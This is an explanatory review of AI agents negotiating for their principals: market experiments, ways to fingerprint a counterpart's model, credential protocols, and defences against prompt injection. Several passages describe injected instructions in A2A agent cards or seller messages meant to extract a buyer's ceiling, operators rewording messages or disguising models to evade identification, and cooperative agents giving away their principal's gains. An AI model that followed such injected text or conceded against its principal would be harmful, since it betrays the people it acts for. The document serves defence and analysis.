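Some cooperative agents accepted books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one. Among colleagues, that may be what everyone would have wanted. An agent that did the same on an open market would be giving away its principal's gains to strangers, and a counterpart could falsely claim that it was about to get nothing.

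The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their principals, but the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

### Whether the model or the prompt matters more

Project Deal had suggested the same, on weaker evidence. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, such as lowball opening offers. These participants' items were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference well within the range of chance. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but their sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the gain shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that was also not significant.

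The agents did follow some of their instructions. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent stayed in character from its first post to its last deal. It also told the whole market that it could spend up to 100 dollars on a bike.

One problem with concluding from Project Deal that prompts hardly matter is that an asking price is also an instruction. If higher asking prices led to higher sale prices, then the prompt did affect the result, through the price it set rather than its tone. This is plausible because final prices in the car-purchase experiment closely followed the first price anyone named. But the people who asked for more may also have had better things to sell, and Project Deal can't separate the two explanations because participants chose their own asking prices.

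The estimates are also imprecise. For aggressive buyers, the published figures are compatible with anything from paying about $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more. That range includes $2.45 less, the estimated effect of having Opus. So the lack of a significant effect doesn't mean that the prompt mattered less than the model.

People who ask for an aggressive agent may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how badly they want to sell. Project Swap largely avoids this problem because the researchers changed the instructions themselves and repeated the same trades many times. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension between its Project Deal result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

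In the MIT tournament, by contrast, prompts decided the rankings, but every agent ran on the same model, so the model could not explain any of the differences. A ranking can also make small differences look large, because 278 prompts will fill every place from first to last even if the best one earns only slightly more than the average. The tournament shows that prompts can matter but not how much they matter compared with models, so it is compatible with Anthropic's results.

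That comparison depends heavily on which models and prompts the researchers include. Suppose that, for the machined part, a strong model gets the buyer a price 2 lower than a weak one, and a firm prompt gets a price 6 lower than a soft one. If buyers are split evenly among the four combinations and the effects add, the prompts account for 90 percent of the variance in price. If the two prompts instead differed by only 1, the same models would account for 80 percent of the variance.

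Project Deal was probably closer to the second case. All its prompts came from the same short interview, and participants mainly added a price and a sentence or two about manner. The MIT entrants wrote theirs from scratch. Some built in long hidden preparation, and one used prompt injection. However, the difference between Project Deal's models was about as large as Anthropic could make it with its own products at the time. A comparison between two companies' leading models might have found a smaller effect, although Liang and Xu's swaps of such models still shifted the split noticeably. The patience settings, which Liang and Xu varied widely, mattered far more than the model's tier.

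Skill in writing prompts may also explain some of the difference. The MIT entrants could revise their prompts after seeing results, whereas Project Deal's participants had one interview and no feedback. But prompting skill can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the instructions for the re-runs in Project Swap, and the model still mattered more than the instructions. However, an instruction to be ruthless is a much smaller intervention than a full method for preparing and bargaining.

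The type of market could also matter. Each agent at MIT could deal only with its paired counterpart, so a tough manner could directly win better terms. In Project Deal, a seller who disliked a lowball offer could wait for another buyer. Nobody has tested whether such competition weakens the effect of prompts more than the effect of models.

Prompts may also matter more for some models than for others. In PieArena, planning software improved the weaker negotiators most and hardly changed GPT-5's performance. If good instructions work the same way, a professional prompt would help an agent on Haiku more than one on Opus, and neither the model nor the prompt would matter more in every case. Running the best and worst MIT prompts on several models, with every combination negotiating against every other, would test this. Without that test, a buyer facing an unknown agent can't conclude from Anthropic's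 markets that only the model matters, because the agent's operator may have put far more work into the prompt than the 69 volunteers did in ten minutes.

Anthropic ran both markets with its own employees and models. It charges more for its stronger models, so it benefits from a finding that a better model pays for itself. However, it also published the results that were not significant, and the random assignment in Project Deal made it hard to favor Opus.

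### People who played suppliers to a chatbot

The Dutch study that Britt summarises ran three controlled experiments on contract renewals, with people on the other side. The competitive prompt got the buyer better terms than the collaborative one and led to faster agreements. The speed is unexpected, since dominant agents in the MIT work reached an impasse more often.

The researchers also had some participants supply a non-critical item and others a bottleneck item, one that the buyer needs and can't easily get elsewhere. A supplier of a bottleneck item should be able to hold out for more, but the type of item made no significant difference. Britt takes this as a sign that such chatbots work well in many settings. It could equally mean that the participants didn't use their leverage, perhaps because they had no real business at stake. A real supplier of a scarce part would probably be harder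 to bargain down.

Britt doesn't name the study's authors or say who paid for it. Una, which published the summary, sells access to contracts it has already negotiated, and the summary ends by suggesting that firms join Una instead of negotiating.

### A prototype with invented companies

*When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), from the MACH Alliance, an industry group for business software, describes a fictitious retailer that needs 100 tents and will pay at most $94 for each. Its agent negotiates simultaneously with the agents of several invented suppliers, whose lowest prices are $86, $89 and $95. Members of the working group wrote the software for both sides, so the result is a test of a design and provides little evidence of what real suppliers would charge.

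In an early version, the $89 supplier was missing and the buyer had no rival quotation to cite. Over 20 runs it paid an average of $91.88, and in 3 of them it paid its full limit of $94. Someone who watched any single run would have seen a deal within the rules, and the developers found the weakness only by looking at all 20 results together. The owner of the folding bike had the same difficulty, but a firm can repeat the negotiation in a simulator.

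Competition between suppliers doesn't seem to have changed the typical price much, although MACH Alliance reasonably blames the earlier high prices on the lack of an alternative. In the standard run of the later version, with both suppliers competing, the buyer paid $91.68 a tent, only 20 cents less than the earlier average. The price was above $91 in more than half of the later runs that used language models. The software had changed between versions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the cheapest supplier would have accepted $86, and the buyer usually paid well above that.

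The retailer could also pay more because of a timing fault, even if its agent bargained well. To prevent this, the buyer's software waits for every supplier's final answer before accepting an offer. Without that rule, the order would go to whichever acceptable supplier replied first. In the standard run, the two final offers were $91.68 and $92.24 per unit, so a slow connection from the cheaper supplier could have cost the retailer $56 on the order, and every record would still have shown a valid deal at a permitted price.

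The suppliers' behaviour depended just as much on the developers' choices. When language models first played the suppliers, five runs in a row ended at exactly the supplier's lowest price, because the suppliers had no reason to walk away. The developers then gave each supplier private circumstances, such as another interested buyer or a quarter that was about to end.

### What firms report about their own negotiations

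Most of the published commercial results come from firms that sell or use the software, and these firms seldom state what they measure a saving against. Suppose a supplier of the machined part charged 90 last year, expects to face an agent this year, and opens at 95. The agent brings the price down to 92. The vendor can report a saving of 3 percent on the quotation, although the buyer pays 2 percent more than last year. Pactum's average saving of 3 percent for Walmart may well rest on a better comparison, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it does. Britt mentions "consistent savings" at major shipping and manufacturing firms without giving an amount.

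A large buyer with 2,000 suppliers could measure the effect properly by randomly assigning half of them to one version of its agent and half to another, then comparing the changes in price. Random assignment would serve the same purpose as the parallel markets in Project Deal. The test would need many contracts, since even 782 deals left Anthropic with an uncertainty of about $2 either way on an average price of $20. Companies that already negotiate on this scale have enough contracts, but they also have good reason to keep the results from their suppliers.

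None of these trials involved agents for firms that were strangers to each other. Anthropic's participants were colleagues, the Dutch suppliers were people rather than agents, and the tent companies were fictional. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published between its two markets, Anthropic wrote that it still had "a lot of uncertainty" about what dealings between agents look like at scale. It said that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble with a long-lived peer that has its own goals, a description that also fits a supplier.

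Anthropic has since been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching a fair result, according to the Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网. It is working on norms for how its models should negotiate with one another, including how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of the other side. A person familiar with the work said the company wants agents to be sceptical but not paranoid. Anthropic declined to comment. Its two markets offer little guidance on how wary agents should be, because the agents in them worked for colleagues who had little reason to cheat one another.

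## Identifying a counterpart's model or prompt from its conversation

A buyer that keeps the messages from its negotiations has some evidence about the agents that wrote them. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests two ways of using such evidence, both of which need only ordinary conversation. Attribution picks an agent's base model or system prompt from a list of known candidates. Fingerprinting decides whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt, even if that agent is new to the method. The buyer of the machined part might use attribution to learn that the supplier's agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, and fingerprinting to learn that the same agent cheated it in March under another company's name.

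### From a conversation to a model's name

White and colleagues built their attribution method in four steps:

1. They had a "detective" agent, running on the small model Qwen-4B-Instruct, talk to agents built from six base models and 40 system prompts. This produced 240,000 transcripts on 70 topics. Most topics were customer service or persuasion, but four set up a price negotiation: over a designer's quote, a used phone, a rent and a flea-market item.
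2. They kept only the other agent's messages and turned them into numbers. Some of these numbers count words and short runs of characters, with more weight for those that are rare across the conversations. About 30 others describe style, such as commas per 100 words, the share of contractions and how much sentence length varies.
3. They fitted a classifier, which gives every feature a weight for each candidate model. For a new conversation it calculates *score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … for each model, where the *x*s are the features and the *w*s are that model's weights, and picks the model with the highest score.
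4. They tested it on a fifth of the conversations after fitting it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth.

The classifier identified the correct base model 98 percent of the time. It even distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same model, with 95 percent accuracy. The other four candidates were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-4B, so the test included no Claude or Gemini model and no current flagship.

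The test conditions also favoured the classifier. Its training data probably included the same prompts and topics, and the same detective had asked all the questions. A real supplier's prompt would not be in that training data.

System prompts were harder to identify. With only two candidate prompts, average accuracy ranged from 78 percent for agents on GPT-OSS-20B to 97 percent for those on GPT-4.1-nano. With 20 candidates, it fell to between 20 and 55 percent, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The classifier could easily tell a full prompt from a two-sentence summary of it, but was right less than 80 percent of the time when telling a prompt from its paraphrase. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which no buyer could collect for prompts that suppliers keep secret and rewrite often.

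### Deciding whether two conversations match

Fingerprinting does not require a list. White and colleagues trained a small language model to read two transcripts together and output the probability that they came from the same agent. The training pairs used 15 of the prompts, and the test pairs used five others. Both transcripts in a pair were on the same topic. In non-matching pairs, the agents shared a base model and differed only in their prompts. This is the hardest case because differences between base models can't be used to tell the agents apart.

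The usual measure for such a test is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1. The trained model reached 0.77 from a single pair of conversations, compared with 0.59 for counting shared words. Its AUC rose to about 0.83 with five conversations per agent and to 0.94 with 50. It was 0.75 from one pair of conversations when the agents' base models were also absent from training.

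Further tests used agents on GPT-4.1-nano, which were easier to match than average. The AUC was 0.87 with three turns, about 0.81 with two and 0.69 with only the first. Changing the detective, the topics or the randomness of the agent's replies lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. In longer conversations, the opening was the most informative. Excerpts from after the sixth turn had an AUC of only about 0.77, perhaps because by then an agent is mostly responding to what the other side has said.

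An operator might try to hide an agent by having another model reword its messages. White and colleagues simulated this by telling GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every reply without changing its meaning. The AUC fell by 0.10 but returned to 0.94 with ten pairs of conversations. They conclude that their method relies more on what an agent says than on its style. That seems right for these prompts, since an agent told to be a motivational coach will give different advice from one told to be tactful, even after rewording. They report the paraphrase test only for fingerprinting. Base-model attribution depends directly on wording and punctuation, and they cite earlier work in which paraphrasing undermined such attribution.

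### Airline assistants and suspected scammers

White and colleagues also tested fingerprinting on agents they had not built. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants, removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and flight details, and dropped the first turn. Fingerprinting reached an AUC of 0.87 with one pair of conversations and 0.93 with 50.

This is encouraging, but the task was in one way easier than the laboratory one, because two airlines' assistants will describe different baggage rules and booking procedures and may also run on different models. Assistants for suppliers of similar parts could sound much more alike.

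The other test was to tell whether two conversations came from the same account. It used messages from suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, collected by a system that posed as a victim. The raw AUC was 0.96, largely because scammers repeat whole messages. After White and colleagues removed the repeated messages, it was 0.81 according to their results section but 0.87 according to their introduction. The 0.96 figure still has some practical value for a buyer, since a dishonest supplier that reuses its script is easy to catch. But an account is only a rough substitute for an agent, because its owner could change the prompt between conversations, or a person could have written some of the messages.

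### What a flag means when matches are rare

Suppose a buyer tests whether each new supplier's agent is the same as one that cheated the buyer before, and 50 of 1,000 new suppliers use that agent. The test correctly flags 70 percent of those 50, or 35 suppliers. It also wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 950, or 285 suppliers. Only 35 of the 320 flagged suppliers are matches, so a flagged supplier has about an 11 percent chance of being a match.

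The same calculation works with odds:

*odds after a flag* = *odds before* × (share of matches flagged ÷ share of others flagged).

Here a flag raises the odds of a match from 5:95 to 5:95 × 70/30, or about 0.12 to 1, which is an 11 percent chance. A flag from this test multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so the resulting chance depends on what the buyer already knew. If the new supplier shares the old one's bank account, and the buyer therefore thinks a match is as likely as not, a flag raises the chance to 70 percent.

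The 70 and 30 percent rates are close to those White and colleagues measured for one pair of conversations. The table uses their measured rates for the same 1,000 suppliers.

| Evidence and threshold | Matches flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, loose threshold | 64.5% | 29.3% | 10% |
| One pair, stricter threshold | 36.7% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 50 conversations per agent | 76.1% | 7.3% | 35% |

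These rates are approximate. Elsewhere the paper lists a threshold that catches 46 percent of matches from one pair and flags 5 percent of the others. Those figures can't come from the same test as the table's second row, because a stricter threshold never catches more matches than a looser one. If these figures are correct, a flag would be right about 33 percent of the time, so a buyer that rejected every flagged supplier would still mostly reject honest ones.

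A false alarm also becomes more likely when a buyer compares several suppliers with one another. The buyer with quotations of 95, 97 and 98 has three pairs to check. If the companies are unconnected and the test wrongly flags each pair 30 percent of the time, independently of the other pairs, there is a 66 percent chance that it flags at least one pair.

### Questions that help to identify a model

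In other methods, the tester chooses which questions to ask the agent. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025), an influential example, sends eight fixed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Some of the questions resemble attacks, and most have nothing to do with a typical agent's job.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, fit the questions to the agent instead. (They call this fingerprinting, but it is attribution in the sense used here, because the result is a name from a list.) A helper model first writes a question on the agent's own subject that calls for one clear line of reasoning. A parts supplier's agent might have to explain which design change would shorten delivery most. The method then makes three comparisons:

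- It puts the same question to every candidate model and compares the answers with the agent's.
- It gives each candidate the beginning of the agent's answer and compares its continuation with what the agent actually wrote. This works because a model generally finds its own text more predictable than other models do.
- It asks the agent and the candidates a follow-up question, with the agent's first answer as context.

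Each comparison scores similarity of meaning and overlap in wording, and the method picks the candidate with the highest total. Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 prompts, with 27 candidates. The method identified the right model 56 to 66 percent of the time with one initial question, depending on the question, and 80.6 percent of the time with three. LLMmap identified the right model 36.6 percent of the time. A filter for off-topic messages would have blocked 133 of LLMmap's 144 questions but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54, counting each question once per prompt.

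In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify an agent's model from how it uses tools rather than from its conversation. They ask the agent to copy an awkward string of characters into a form that rejects badly formatted input. Models split text into different units, so they tend to make different mistakes, and they also correct them differently after an error message. One model may cut the string short and fail again, while another formats it properly. Zhao and colleagues model the order of these corrections and choose the candidate most likely to have produced it.

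AgentTrace picked the correct model from six candidates, all now old, 65 percent of the time from one string, 93 percent from ten and 96 percent from 50. Five of the six models had prompts telling them to pose as GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6 percent of the time, not far above the 17 percent expected from guessing.

### What a buyer could use in one short negotiation

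A negotiation over a machined part may last five messages, and the buyer sees only the supplier's replies.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Use in one short negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, attribution | Many labelled conversations with each candidate model | Yes, without special questions |
| White and colleagues, fingerprinting | An earlier conversation with the suspected agent | Yes, but one pair is weak evidence |
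| Li and colleagues | Access to the candidate models, and two to six extra questions | Possibly, if the agent answers at length |
| LLMmap | Eight fixed questions | Unlikely, because the agent may refuse them |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sight of the agent's tool calls and errors | Rarely |

Attribution from ordinary conversation is the most practical choice, because the buyer can do the demanding work in advance and the supplier sees nothing unusual. AdaptPrint needs no training, and Li and colleagues put its cost at about 4 cents per agent. But it compares long explanations, so it has little to work with when a seller's agent replies "92, three weeks". AgentTrace might suit a buyer that runs its own ordering portal, which takes forms from suppliers' agents and records the failures.

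Fingerprinting cannot achieve its 0.94 result in a first negotiation, because that result requires 50 conversations with the new agent and 50 with the old one. A marketplace that handles thousands of negotiations could collect that many.

A buyer might instead ask its own agent which model it is talking to, though a dedicated classifier is clearly better. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, gave models a single response and asked them to pick its source from five model families or say they couldn't tell. The models, which are now old, were good at recognising their own family and poor at recognising most others. They were right 34 percent of the time about models released before their own training data ended, but only 15 percent of the time about newer ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the exact version, it was right between 0 and 26 percent of the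 time.

### Unlisted, changing and disguised models

A simple classifier always picks a name from its list, even if the right one isn't there. White and colleagues' test would identify a supplier running on Claude Opus 5.5 as one of the six old models. AdaptPrint can return "none of these" when the best candidate is not far enough ahead of the second. Li and colleagues found that requiring a larger lead made it reject more unlisted models but also more correct identifications. Modified models are also difficult to identify. When Li and colleagues tested two specialised versions of Llama-3.1-8B at six randomness settings each, AdaptPrint traced 8 of the 12 cases to the original model.

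These methods also assume that one model writes all the replies, but a service may send easy messages to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. AdaptPrint partly avoids this problem because it asks two questions in a row on the same topic, which will probably go to the same model, though Li and colleagues have not tested this systematically. An operator can also update the model, which would make old conversations a poor guide. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists such updates among the things that weaken identification from behaviour, along with differences in system prompts, filtered inputs and randomness in the replies. None of the tests above covers a person who edits a chatbot's suggestions before sending them.

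Disguise is more serious because the operator chooses it, and rewording a message takes only one extra call to a cheap model. Rewording by GPT-4o-mini made fingerprinting less accurate without defeating it, but the model had no instructions to evade detection. A determined operator could reword its messages repeatedly and check each version against a copy of the detector. Operators can also disguise the model itself. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained weaker models to pass as stronger ones and got them past existing identification methods.

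An operator that only wants to avoid being linked to its past can take the easier option of writing a new prompt. Under White and colleagues' definition, a new prompt makes a different agent, so even a perfect fingerprinting test would correctly report no match.

### A name without orders or an owner

Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier's agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, which negotiated weakly in TERMS-Bench and made concessions in a recognisable way. The supplier may still have given the agent planning software or a fixed minimum price.

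In these experiments, fingerprinting was sensitive mostly to the prompt's tone. White and colleagues' 20 basic prompts are instructions to be concise, empathetic, playful and so on, and none sets a price limit or forbids concessions. Two prompts that differ only in "never go below 85" and "never go below 88" could produce almost identical conversations until the price reaches 88. The method has difficulty telling a prompt from its paraphrase, which suggests that it would miss such a small change, even though the price limit is the part of the prompt the buyer would most like to know.

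A match doesn't identify an owner either. Two honest suppliers may buy the same sales agent from the same software firm and leave the standard prompt unchanged. Fingerprinting would correctly match their agents, but the buyer might then accuse them of being one company. The test also wouldn't expose the wholesaler behind the three quotations if each of its companies used a different agent. The method works best against operators who are both dishonest and careless, as many mass scammers seem to be.

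### Whether identification has improved a deal

No study appears to show an agent identifying its counterpart's model or prompt from the conversation and using that knowledge to get a better price than an otherwise identical agent without it. White, Li, Zhao and their colleagues all measure how often the identification is right.

The nearest evidence comes from tasks other than bargaining. Choi and colleagues told models whom they were dealing with instead of making them guess. When a model explained a maths problem to another, knowing the other's name raised weaker solvers' accuracy by up to 10 percent, apparently because the explanations became more detailed. Models also usually won more often when they knew which model would judge their answers. Knowing a target model's name gave no clear advantage in getting it to break its safety rules. Models can therefore sometimes use a name, but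 the two tasks where it helped reward fitting an answer to the other side's abilities or tastes, whereas a buyer has to exploit a weakness while the seller resists. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, even a ranked list of the other side's priorities did not reliably help, and a model's name is less directly useful than such a list.

Research on automated negotiators before language models took a more direct approach. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) proposed classifying an opponent's strategy from its earlier bids so that an agent could adapt during the negotiation. Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) designed such an agent in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*. They trained a separate bidding strategy against each of several known negotiators. During a negotiation, a classifier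 uses the offers received to estimate how closely the opponent resembles each of these negotiators, and the agent switches to the matching strategy or combines several.

Each label in that design comes with a way of bargaining, which attribution doesn't provide. The design also works regardless of who wrote the prompt or whether another model rewords the messages, as long as the offers stay the same. A seller can still bluff with its offers, but holding out for a high price risks losing the sale, while changing its style has almost no downside.

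A proper test of attribution would give a buyer's agent a plan for each model it might face, then have it bargain with sellers running on each of those models. One group of agents would get no label for the seller's model, a second would get the classifier's best guess, and a third would get the true name. The difference in price between the second and third groups would show how much more buyers pay because of the classifier's mistakes. If the third group got no better prices than the first, a more accurate classifier wouldn't help.

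## Credentials and safeguards when the counterpart stays unidentified

A buyer can only guess from a supplier's messages what wrote them, but the supplier could prove something about its agent. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that "who or what is really on the other end" of an agent's transaction is an unresolved question. The credentials available in late 2026 mostly help establish who is on the other end rather than what.

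### Issuing, presenting and checking a credential

A credential relies on two linked keys. Software signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The manufacturer could use a credential to prove to a supplier that an agent may buy parts on its behalf.

1. The agent's software creates the two keys. The manufacturer then issues a credential, a signed statement that whoever holds this private key may order parts for it until the end of the year.
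2. The supplier's software sends a random number that it has never used before. The agent's software signs the number and returns it with the credential.
3. The supplier's software checks both signatures, the expiry date and a list of cancelled credentials.

The random number stops an eavesdropper from reusing an old answer. The supplier must also know that the manufacturer's public key is genuine, so it usually has to trust a third party, such as a bank or payment network, to have checked it.

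A valid signature shows which key signed an order but not why. If a seller's injected instruction gains control of the buyer's model, and the model can call the signing function, the fraudulent order will still have a valid signature. The private key is therefore safer in ordinary software that checks each order before signing it.

### Agent descriptions

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. It gives agents from different companies a common way to exchange messages and tasks, but by design it leaves each agent's model and prompt hidden. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed as a goal that agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the protocol doesn't describe what a vendor's agent does inside its own process.

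Each agent publishes a card, a file that lists its skills, its web addresses and the login methods it accepts. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use this card. An impostor can copy a supplier's card and change only the address, so that the buyer's messages go to the impostor. The card's descriptions can also contain injected instructions, which the buyer's model reads before the negotiation begins.

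A signature on the card protects against the first attack. The supplier's software arranges the card's contents in a standard order and signs the result, and the buyer's software repeats the arrangement and checks the signature. The signature doesn't help if the supplier wrote the hostile text. Signing and checking are both optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The buyer must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, and A2A has no standard registry in which to look it up.

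### Signed purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google gave to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, records what a buyer has authorised. *AP2 Mandates* explains how it works within UCP, a protocol for online shopping. The seller signs the terms of the sale. The buyer's platform then signs a checkout mandate that contains those terms and the seller's signature, and a separate payment mandate releases the money. If the seller later demands 95 for a part sold at 92, the buyer has a document that shows the price of 92 and carries both signatures. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification provides for using mandates as evidence in disputes.

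The FIDO Alliance reports that that version also lets an agent buy with no human present, on instructions the user approved in advance. This creates a problem for bargaining if the instructions include a price ceiling, such as 95, and the seller can read them, because the seller then knows the buyer's reservation price before making an offer.

Selective disclosure can hide the ceiling. The issuer signs a scrambled version of each statement in the credential, and the holder later reveals only the statements that the other side needs. AP2's mandates use a format that supports this. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft since replaced by a newer one, proposed the same technique for A2A agents. The seller can't check a hidden ceiling, so someone else has to, such as the buyer's payment provider.

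Few sellers can handle mandates yet. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026, and in July *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, still described adoption as limited to early pilots. Under the August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates apply only when both the business and the buyer's platform support them.

### The payment networks' checks

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop check that a visiting program is an approved shopping agent. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop looks up the public key in a directory. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers with limited uses.

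A bank can't learn from either check what the customer asked for. EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework to address this. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

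A seller may have to support several agentic protocols. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the networks are trying to connect their protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win.

These systems suit shopping much better than procurement. They protect card payments, which happen after the two sides have agreed on a price, and a manufacturer buying 10,000 parts will probably pay by invoice.

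### Academic proposals

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as the underlying model and its record of incidents. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues described a way to connect an agent to its principal by extending the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third, which the user issues, links the two and states what the agent may do and until when.

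| Scheme | Owner | Authority to sign | Base model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | Only if the buyer trusts the key | No | No | No |
| AP2 mandates | Yes, through trusted keys | Yes | No | No |
| Card networks' checks | The agent's operator and the payment account | For the payment | No | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Stated but not proved | No |

Proof of ownership would make it easier to sue a dishonest seller and harder for that seller to relaunch under a new name, but it wouldn't reveal the seller's cost. It also might not expose the wholesaler behind the three quotations, because the wholesaler's three companies could each present a genuine credential in their own names. The buyer would need an issuer that also certifies who ultimately owns each company.

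### What hardware attestation could add

When a supplier signs a statement that its agent runs on a certain model, the signature proves only that the supplier made the statement. Hardware attestation would link the statement to the software that is running. Some processors can seal off part of their memory and compute a short code, called a hash, from the program loaded there. The hash changes if anyone alters the program. The processor signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer, and the buyer compares the hash with the one the model's developer has published.

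If the sealed memory also held the prompt, the buyer would know that nobody had swapped the model or rewritten the prompt since the first message. If the supplier rents a closed model over the internet, the model's developer would have to provide the attestation from its own servers.

A supplier that owns the server can also tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to read a server's memory traffic. They extracted attestation keys from up-to-date machines, and a supplier with such a key could sign false hashes. Running the agent at an independent data centre makes this harder, but the buyer must then trust the data centre's operator too.

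The hash of a prompt doesn't reveal its contents. To prove what the prompt says, a supplier would have to show it, and an instruction such as "never go below 85" would reveal the supplier's bargaining position. A supplier whose prompt says "never go below 88" might be happy to show it, because a commitment helps more when the buyer can see it. So if disclosure were voluntary, buyers would mostly see the prompts that help suppliers. They could reasonably suspect that suppliers who hid their prompts had lower limits, but only if proving a limit were easy enough for every supplier.

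The two sides could instead attest a neutral program. Each would send it a private figure, and the program would return the midpoint as the price if the buyer's figure was at least as high as the seller's. But if the buyer enters 100 and the price comes back as 85, the buyer can work out that the seller entered 70 and use that in the next order. Both sides also have a reason to enter false figures, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, similarly concludes from the history of trading rules that new technology shifts the burden of such impossibility results without removing them.

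### Limits outside the model

A buyer can protect itself without learning anything about the seller. The simplest way is to enforce the ceiling of 95 in ordinary code, an approach that stopped nearly all unauthorised commitments in Liu's security tests. Unlike the stricter prompt Liu tried, this approach blocks only deals that the principal has ruled out. An outdated ceiling can still block a good deal, for instance if a shortage has made the part worth 110. The code also doesn't stop a seller from pushing the price up to 95.

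The seller will find it harder to learn the buyer's ceiling if a separate program chooses each offer and passes only that number to the model that writes the messages. The model then can't reveal the ceiling. The program must not answer questions such as "Would 93 be acceptable?", because a seller that got the model to ask repeatedly could narrow a range of 100 to less than 1 with seven answers. The program can instead issue offers from a schedule, though a patient seller may still guess the ceiling as the offers rise more slowly.

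Several GLEE entrants left nearly all decisions to ordinary code, so the division of labour is practical. But no published test appears to compare the same agent with and without the limit in its prompt, so the effect on lost deals is unknown. The deals most likely to be lost are those that involve trades across several issues. If the supplier offers one-week delivery for a little more money, and the pricing program assigns no value to faster delivery, the agent will turn down a trade that would help both sides.

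### The counterpart's text as data

Developers can also keep the counterpart's words away from the model that makes decisions. A separate model with no tools reads the supplier's message and enters the terms in a form, such as a price of 92 and delivery in 21 days. The rest of the system receives only the form. An injected order to reveal the budget doesn't reach the deciding model, because the form has no field for such an order.

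Debenedetti and colleagues describe a more general version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside text, and a second model extracts facts from that text but can't act. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard security test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The tasks were office work such as handling email, so the difference is only a rough guide to how many deals such a system would lose.

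An injected message might still make the reading model enter 82 instead of 92. The buyer's software can catch this by sending the completed form back for the supplier to confirm or sign. A form also excludes honest explanations. If it has no field for tolerances, the buyer won't see a supplier's note that the price would fall to 84 with a slightly looser tolerance on one hole.

### Rival quotations and fixed rules

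Competition can make a seller's type matter less. Suppose each seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 70 and 100, and the buyer promises to buy from the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid. A seller does best by bidding its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it receives. Being patient, obstinate or charming gains it nothing. If all the sellers bid this way, the buyer pays 90 on average with two sellers, 85 with three and 80 with five.

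This depends on the sellers being independent. The wholesaler with three companies could bid 70 through one and 100 through the others, and collect 100. The sellers also have to trust the buyer not to invent a second-lowest bid. Adding a rival hardly lowered the price in MACH Alliance's test, but the agents there haggled instead of submitting sealed bids.

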